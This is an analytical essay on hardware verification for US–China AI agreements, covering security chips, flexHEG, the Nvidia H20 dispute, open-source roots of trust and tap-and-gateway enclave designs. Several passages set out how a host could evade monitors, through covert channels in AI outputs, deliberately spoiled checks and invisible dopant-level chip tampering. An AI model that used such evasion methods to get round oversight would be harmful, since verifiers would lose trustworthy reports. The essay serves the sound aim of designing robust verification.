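Baker and colleagues think AI chips are a poor place for the root of trust, at least for now. The verifying state may distrust the chips' designers and manufacturers, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. Chipmakers also compete on speed and tend to put security second. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, does not give its AI chips a region reserved for security functions, although several security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this would improve security. No update could fix a hardware flaw discovered after an agreement took effect, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

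They see better prospects for separate devices attached to existing chips. They want all parties to use the same design for sensors inside a host's data centre, and they want it to be as simple as possible and open for everyone to inspect. The host would scan the devices, take some of them apart and watch the factory that makes them. They expect the verifying state to get the computers that analyse the results from suppliers it trusts.

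In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a different device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would accompany each AI chip. It would consist of a guarantee processor, which checks what the chip is doing, and a secure enclosure, which protects against tampering. They consider building it into new chips or adding it to existing ones.

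In their study of international uses, Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to set the standard. It could review an existing design, develop a new one jointly, or combine processors from rival blocs so that each side needs to trust only its own. They doubt that current commercial designs would pass, because their makers worked quickly and planned for weaker attackers. Open-source designs are more promising, but a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on an entirely new design. Jetway took much the same view of the TPM in 2007, though it wanted to do the work in China alone.

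Aarne and Petrie do not think one bloc should make the other's guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict the other bloc's AI chips in unexpected ways. They are less concerned about the enclosure that protects the chips. One bloc could build it for the other, since the builder would have no access to the chips once they were in use.

This proposal is compatible with the plan for a trusted cluster, even though the verifying state supplies the cluster's computers, because the two kinds of hardware have different powers. A guarantee processor is part of the host's own AI equipment and may be able to stop it. A trusted cluster is separate, so the host's data centre keeps running even if the cluster fails or misbehaves. A host could therefore reasonably accept a rival's chip in the cluster but refuse the same chip in its own servers.

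*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautiously favours rivals developing verification methods together, as far down into the hardware as they can, because each would then have more reason to trust the result. But the work could reveal secrets. Engineers who design a checking device for an AI chip may need to know a lot about that chip, and inspectors could learn a data centre's weaknesses. A partner could also slip in a back door. Devices that don't require detailed knowledge of the AI chip would avoid some of these problems.

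The introductory part of the flexHEG series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is the most hopeful of these works. It presents the technology as a way for states to verify promises without giving up privacy or sovereignty, and urges an early start because early frameworks can shape a technology for decades. The TPM's history supports the point about early frameworks, but it is discouraging. American companies started early, and by the time German officials objected to the second version, its framework was hard to change. An early start would help much more if the states that would eventually host the hardware took part.

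### Are rivals harder to satisfy than Germany was?

The German case alone can support a pessimistic view. Germany was an American ally, a German company had a seat on the TCG's board, and the computers were mostly office PCs, but German officials still concluded that the terms were unacceptable for the federal administration. The United States and China trust each other far less, and an AI data centre is worth much more to a spy or saboteur than an office laptop.

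The attackers would also be stronger. Commercial security usually assumes that at least some of the companies involved are honest. Baker and colleagues point out that in a dispute between states, a government could enlist the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data centre's operator and its users in a single deception. They cite an Intel report of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's secure-computing technologies. More recently, researchers with physical access to servers, which a host always has, have broken the protections of several leading secure processors using fairly cheap equipment.

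The optimist's best reply is that a treaty needs each party's consent. The TCG's members wrote the TPM specification, and German experts complained that they could not find out what had become of their comments. A treaty would probably also be reciprocal, with every state the host in some data centres and the verifier in others. A government that insisted on a secret way into the enclave would then have to expect the same device in its own data centres, where the other side might discover the secret and use it.

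Reciprocity gives both states a reason to want a sound design, but it protects them less if one state has much better hackers or chip designers. The stronger state might gamble that it could exploit a flaw its rival would never find. Crypto AG's owners successfully took a similar risk for decades.

Another reason for optimism is that states negotiating an agreement can physically inspect the chips. China argued for domestic TPMs on the grounds that no buyer can tell from a chip's behaviour whether it can be trusted. States can also take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the published design. They would still need to show that the design itself had no back door. They would also need to control how the chips' keys were made, because a microscope would not show whether someone had copied a key during production.

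Aarne and Petrie calculate how well such sampling might work. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of all devices, and an attacker has compromised *n* of them, the chance of testing at least one bad device is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching an attacker who has 1,000 bad devices. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if the attacker has 100 bad devices, and to 0.1 per cent if there is only one. These figures are correct only if inspectors recognise every bad device they test. If they recognise only half, the 63 per cent chance falls to 39 per cent.

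Sampling therefore works fairly well against a host that wants to run a large secret training job, because that takes many compromised devices. It is of little use against theft, since Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a powerful model. On these figures, inspection protects the verifying state more than the host, which would have to rely mainly on guarding the room and the wires.

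The number of places to inspect depends on the verification method. A few enclaves might be enough to analyse the declarations, and officials from both states could guard them around the clock. Nuclear inspectors already work alongside the host state's representatives. But precise monitoring might need a sensor for every AI chip, which Baker and colleagues expect would mean producing and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would leave more of the computing unexplained.

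The optimist's case is the stronger one when an enclave only reports, because the parties can negotiate its design and the host can contain whatever it distrusts. I would put more weight on the German precedent for hardware that can stop a host's AI chips, because even if negotiation produced fairer rules for using that power, a hidden flaw could let someone stop the chips without following them.

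### China's summons of Nvidia

The closest recent test concerned the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

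It also asked for documents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day a Chinese state adviser, Pan Helin, defended the summons as normal international practice, in an article whose headline expressed "zero tolerance" for such risks (CTILS's *Experts* (2025)).

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered at more length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip designed to give the government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. He accepted monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed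 to.

That is close to the German white paper's position, including its insistence on the owner's informed consent. But China had no way to confirm Nvidia's denial, and a company under secret orders would have issued the same denial. No public evidence seems to have appeared since then that the H20 contained a tracking or shutdown function. The regulator had better grounds for its actual case, which was about what American law might soon require.

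### American plans to locate chips

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relayed a report that the bill also left room for later measures, including remote kill switches.

Its drafters allowed several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, companies' own declarations and location signals from the chip. A typical signalling scheme measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer that sent the message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show that no other machine is replying in its place.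 A smuggler who copied the key could use a machine anywhere to reply for the chip, so this method depends on a root of trust, just as attestation does.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections in the text are "periodic" and don't have to be a surprise, so a company could move chips before the inspectors came. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have the same problem.

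The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that month. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

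By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. In the same week Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chip locations for US government audits. Customers know about the software, so the requirement does not contradict Reber's promise that there was no spyware. But they must now consent to it to do business, a condition that would not have been acceptable for a public authority under the German white paper.

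Chinese officials could fairly say that half of their complaint had proved correct, because an American company was about to track chips abroad for the American government. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill's main duties as tracking chips and notifying the government of suspected diversion. The other half of the complaint, remote shutdown, was still only a possibility.

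It is less clear how much the security complaint influenced Chinese purchases. MLex reported that in January 2026 customs officials told firms to stop importing the H200, a more powerful chip that the American government had just approved for sale to China. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), Chinese firms had ordered about two million of them, and officials still allowed purchases in special cases such as university research. Some experts explained the halt as help for domestic chip makers, others as a security measure or a bargaining tactic. The exceptions suggest that officials did not regard every H200 as a serious danger, though they may have thought a hidden shutdown function would do less harm in a university than in a bank.

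Some Chinese buyers did not share the regulator's worry, or thought the chips worth the risk. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner firms had won contracts since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips or equivalents, although the records do not show what anyone delivered. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that the American government had cleared Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China even under licence.

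The H20 dispute shows that China's objection to foreign security chips extends to AI hardware, and that an American proposal was enough to provoke it. The dispute is much weaker evidence of how China would treat a verification agreement. The American proposal would track chips for one government's benefit, give China no information about American data centres, and help keep Chinese firms from getting the chips. China had good reason to reject those terms even if it trusted the hardware. The dispute may still make an agreement harder to reach, because location checks would be useful for verifying one and Chinese officials first encountered them as a tool of American export control.

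## Which verification designs would answer the recorded objections

China and Germany never wrote a list of demands for AI verification hardware, but what they wanted from security chips gives a fair idea of what a host state would ask for. A host that shared all their concerns would set six conditions for a verification device:

- It can use the state's own cryptographic algorithms (China).
- A domestic firm makes it (China).
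- Its maker documents every function (Germany).
- An independent laboratory certifies it (Germany).
- Nobody abroad can use it to stop the host's computers (Germany in 2013, China in the H20 dispute).
- It has no hidden channel that could carry secrets out (both).

The verifying state needs an honest report from equipment on somebody else's territory.

The condition about algorithms is the easiest to meet. A device can compute two digests of every record, one with China's SM3 and one with SHA-256. To swap a record later, a host would have to find a substitute that matched both digests, so each state needs to trust only one of the two hash functions.

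The demand for domestic manufacture is harder to meet. Under a reciprocal treaty both states are hosts, and no single chip can be made domestically in both. But China wanted domestic manufacture so that it could supervise the maker. A shared system could serve the same aim if each state made its own part and every result depended on both parts.

Full documentation can make honest reports harder to get, because a host that knows every test in advance can prepare for it. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public vetting and keeping others secret. Germany's ban on hidden processes would rule out secret functions in the device, but probably not a secret choice of which records to test.

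The table compares five designs, on the assumption that the device only reports and has no power to block the host's AI chips.

| | Chip from a neutral country | Open-source chip | Joint production line | One module from each state | Equipment outside the AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National algorithms | If the maker agrees | Yes | If both states agree | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic manufacture | No | For one state at a time | Shared | Yes | Partly |
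| Full documentation | If the maker agrees | Mostly | Yes | Not for the rival's module | For the simple parts |
| Independent certification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each state certifies its own | For the simple parts |
| No outside shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but either state can block reports | Sensors yes, a gateway perhaps not |
| No hidden channel | Unproven | Unproven | Sampling helps | Only with isolation | The host can check what goes out |
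| Honest reports | Unless a rival has subverted the maker | Only to the state that made the chip | Sampling helps | If each state's own module is sound | If nothing bypasses the equipment |

### A chip from a neutral country

A chip from Switzerland or Singapore would look fair because neither rival would have made it, and its maker would have less reason to cheat than either of them. But both rivals would have a strong reason to subvert the maker, and a small country's security service would have to keep out two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. Foreign agencies have compromised a Swiss company before, when the CIA and the BND secretly owned Crypto AG. If each rival had, say, an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one had succeeded, and each would know only about its own attempt.

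Neutral inspectors are a better idea than neutral chips, because a host can watch what an inspector does in its data centre but can't watch what happens inside a chip. Baker and colleagues think a host might find it easier to believe that a third party would not steal its secrets or tamper with its equipment, though a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence agencies. They mention a compromise in which a state's own verification office hires citizens of other countries to interview the host's staff.

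### Open-source security chips

An open design meets more of the conditions, because any state can study it and make it in its own factory. OpenTitan, a chip that serves as a computer's root of trust, is probably the most advanced example. Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebook laptops with the chip were on sale and that it expected to use the chip in its data centres later in the year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). The Taiwanese firm Nuvoton makes this version. According to the project's own timeline, OpenTitan has a second design, and the company Rivos has based a root of trust on it.

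Firms can buy the chip or manufacture it themselves. Buyers can also take ownership of the chip, which according to Google reduces the need for a supplier to co-sign updates and lets buyers control when they update. That is much of what the German white paper asked for. A Chinese firm could add SM2, SM3 and SM4 to the published design and make the chip in China, which would meet China's two conditions. Jetway had no such design to start from when it set out to redevelop everything itself in the 2000s.

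*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes independent tests in which the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC measured signals that leak from the chip while it works and fired lasers at it to cause errors. The summary is favourable, but it does not list the weaknesses the institute found. The laboratory site has a Common Criteria certificate at level 7, but this does not mean the chip has one. The open-source test software is more useful to a distrustful state, because a Chinese laboratory, for example, could use it to repeat the tests on chips it had bought or made.

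Open designs may also attract more security testing. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues that a hardware security laboratory does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems, because these are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes. Georg Sigl, the director of Fraunhofer AISEC, called open-source hardware vital to "technological sovereignty" in the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. German and Chinese officials would both recognise that goal.

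Caliptra is closer to AI hardware. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents it as an open-source root of trust that designers can build into processors and AI accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of slides from the industry body behind the project, says that anyone may contribute to the design or use it. But a committee of the four founding companies, all American (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. German experts had a similar complaint about TPM 2.0, because they could comment on it but not make the decisions. A state that disagreed with the committee's decision on Caliptra could at least copy the design and change it.

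Caliptra may also reduce the control that chip makers have through their certificates. CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed a specification that would let data-centre operators install their own identity certificates on hardware, independently of the vendor's, and expected Caliptra to adopt it.

An open design, like a public specification, does not show what a factory made. Baker and colleagues point out that the root of trust could be a decoy that is on the chip but not connected to the parts it is meant to check. If the host makes the chip in its own factory, the verifying state has little more reason to believe the chip's reports than if the design were secret.

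### A joint production line

Two states could deal with the factory problem by agreeing on a design, watching a factory make the chips, and taking some of them apart. Arms-control officials already require both the inspecting party and the host to approve equipment of this kind, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. Both must be satisfied that it meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information, and can perform only agreed tasks.

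Watching the factory would make some attacks harder. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's mask, the pattern from which the factory prints the circuits. Their knowledge helps less if the whole factory works for a government that wants the change. The parties would also need a way to cancel any stolen secret key.

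Suppose the factory makes *N* chips, an attacker has altered *k* of them, and inspectors destroy *n* to look inside. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of different ways to pick *n* chips out of *N*. Of these possible samples, C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain no altered chip, because they draw only on the *N* − *k* sound ones. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

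1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Inspectors who destructively examine 200 of 1,000 chips have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip if the attacker has altered ten, but only a 20 per cent chance if the attacker has altered one. To raise the chance to 90 per cent in the second case, they would have to destroy 900 chips.

The states' odds are much better if they need only a few chips. Suppose they choose ten of the surviving 800 at random for an enclave. An attacker who altered one chip would have a 1 per cent chance of getting it installed. Altering more chips raises this chance at first but also makes discovery more likely, so the attacker would do best by altering four. Even then, the chance of getting one installed without the inspectors finding any would be only about 2 per cent. Making far more chips than needed is affordable for a few enclaves, but not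 for sensors on millions of AI chips.

Neither state should choose the sample alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, solve a similar problem with a "coin-flip" protocol:

1. Each state's device picks a random number and commits to it, for example by sending the other a digest.
2. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers.
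3. They compare the numbers bit by bit and write 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the host picked 0110 and the verifying state 1011, the result would be 1101. In practice the numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from the digest. Neither state can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly.

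Like Aarne and Petrie's formula, this one assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Cankaya and colleagues' *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an attack in which researchers changed only a chip's dopants, the impurities that determine how its silicon conducts. This adds no circuits, leaves the layout unchanged, and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. If inspectors could not recognise such a change at all, they would not find it however many chips they destroyed. The paper also cites a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a very capable adversary.

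Sampling also misses any flaw in the design the chips share. Inspectors look for differences between a chip and its design, so a chip that matches a flawed design will pass. Infineon's weak key generation was such a flaw, and a laboratory that compared the affected chips with Infineon's own plans would have found no differences.

### What nuclear inspectors built

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but measurements that could prove it would also reveal the warhead's design. The researchers' answer is the information barrier, a device that analyses the measurements internally and shows only an agreed result. A verification enclave would do much the same for AI models.

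Britain and Norway began cooperating on warhead inspection in 2007. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported a first field test of its information barrier in June 2009, at a mock-up dismantlement facility in Norway. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the state with the warhead, and Britain played an inspecting state without nuclear weapons. They tested two prototypes they had designed together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative further research* (2015) records that work on the barrier continued until 2015, and that students from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States, took part in exercises on how inspections build confidence.

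The project showed that two states can design an information barrier together and test it in an inspection. But the states were allies and the warhead was a stand-in, so the test could not show whether rivals would trust such a device with a real warhead.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton University tried to make the electronics easier to trust by using an old processor. They built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer, and used the barrier to compare gamma radiation from test sources with a stored template. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can examine all of them. A chip made decades ago is also unlikely to contain a back door for warhead inspections, since its makers didn't know it would be used in them.

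*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that old computers "ease but do not eliminate" the problem, because somebody still has to check the software stored on them. It describes an information barrier that uses analogue circuits instead. In tests, the method could distinguish a depleted uranium fake from a highly enriched uranium object with high confidence. The parties would have to agree in advance which part of the signal to measure, for how long, and how to judge the result.

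This record suggests that a complicated chip that both sides trust would be hard to build. Cankaya writes that in thirty years, nuclear researchers have produced no such chips except extremely simple custom ones. A 6502 could compare two digests but could not rerun part of an AI training run. An AI enclave needs fast modern processors, and probably no single processor would satisfy both states.

### One module from each state

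Cankaya's solution is to let each state bring its own. His paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and he invites engineers to point out its mistakes. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about his ideas, gives the reasoning in brief: rivals can agree to physical inspections but probably not to a chip they both trust. The system would work as follows:

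1. Taps on the network cables of the host's AI servers compute digests of the data passing through and send them to both states. The host keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifying state picks some digests at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to an isolated room on its own premises.
3. In that room, each state's computer checks the data against the digests, repeats the AI computation, and judges whether it broke any rule.
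4. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, the result goes to both states. If they disagree, nothing goes out and an investigation begins.

The host commits to all the data before it learns which parts the verifying state will pick. The verifying state can therefore publish much of its method without helping the host cheat, which eases the conflict between documenting the method and getting honest reports.

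A false report requires both computers to give the same wrong answer. Each state controls its own computer, so in practice a host that wants to hide a violation, or a verifying state that wants to invent one, has to subvert the other's. Each state's protection against false reports therefore depends on a machine it made itself. This is probably as close as a shared system can come to meeting China's demand for domestic manufacture.

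Two computers are worse than one for secrecy, however. The verifying state's computer has to read the host's data to check it, so the host must assume that it is designed to send the data to that state, which it can do without any help from the host's computer. Reports also require both computers to agree, so either one can block them all. The host should therefore make sure that its AI chips can keep running without the reports.

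Isolation prevents most leaks. The verifying state's requests enter the room through a one-way link. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together, gives the host a copy of everything that comes out. The host also receives and retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter lets the verifying state's computer confirm that the host passed the result on unchanged. Both states have to trust the splitters, but they contain no software or circuits, and inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

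The verifying state could still program its computer to leak information through deliberate disagreements. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault and proposes a limit on how many the host will tolerate. But the choice of which checks to spoil also conveys information. If there were 1,000 checks a year and the host tolerated ten faults, there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns, or roughly 78 bits, which is enough to leak a good password but far too little to leak an AI model.

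*A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes Myst, a device that engineers built on a similar principle. It uses more than a hundred commercial security chips that share the work of generating keys, decrypting and signing. It remains secure even if several chips are malicious, and the safeguards add less than 1 per cent to decryption and signing times. Two states could protect an enclave's signing key in this way, using chips from both. The method would not protect the host's model as easily, because each computer in Cankaya's system has to read the model to run it.

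Cankaya hopes that zero-knowledge proofs may one day replace the isolated room. The host could use them to prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without showing anyone the data. Cankaya treats them as a second option until the technique matures.

### Equipment outside the AI chip

The computers in the isolated room need evidence to work on. If that evidence comes from equipment outside the AI chips, neither state has to trust the chips' maker to record it honestly. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where it would do three things to the traffic:

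- It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header in which the host could hide a message, using numbers from the coin-flip protocol.
- It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
- It computes digests of the packets' contents and sends only these to the verifying state.

Checking records does not destroy them, so the verifying state can check many more records than chips. A sample of 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand.

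The largest gap is that the host could hide messages in the AI's own answers. When a computer repeats an AI computation, rounding differences can change the result slightly, so the verifying state has to tolerate some variation, which the host could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) this way. A data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then send out 40 million hidden bits per second. At that rate, the host could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in less than three days.

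They present this as a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. The remedy is to make the computations exactly repeatable. They note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software for this in April 2026. Faked hardware failures would leave a much smaller gap, around 1,000 bits a day.

The host can recompute every digest that leaves the gateway, which largely answers the worry about hidden channels. The gateway's power over the data centre is a more serious problem. All traffic has to pass through the part of the gateway that rewrites packets, so a fault or sabotage there could cut the data centre off from its customers. By contrast, traffic on the main cable continues if a computer attached to an optical splitter fails. The host could reduce the risk by supplying the packet-rewriting part itself, since both states can check its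 output.

The verifying state has to be sure that data has no other way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio signals, power lines and even heat as possible routes. The gateway would also only make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, not stop the host from doing that work inside.

### Prototypes from 2025 and 2026

Electric power sensors could reveal some of the work that never reaches the gateway. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, using sensors from the hardware firm Amodo Design. The recordings cover training, answering users' requests and work unrelated to AI. Some include training hidden in a workload declared as answering users' requests. But monitoring one chip in a cooperative laboratory is much easier than monitoring a data centre whose owner wants to deceive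 inspectors.

Most other hardware is at an earlier stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring and physical inspection as ready for use, but finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most still require research. Its examples are meters inside AI chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link of the sort data centres commonly use. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at full speed, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a data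 centre that only answers users' requests. It is still unclear whether the light in the faster links between AI chips would remain strong enough after a splitter divided it.

A demonstration that Lawfare describes came closer to the work of an enclave. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several parties could inspect code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. The demonstration relied on hardware designed to keep computations secret, so the participants had to trust its maker. A British institute and an American company can probably accept this, but two rival states might not.

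*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. The effort so far looks small. Amodo Design rated four of the 17 engineering tasks that taps and repeated computation would require as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, according to a status report relayed by *Fides*, an open-source project that imitates a network tap in software.
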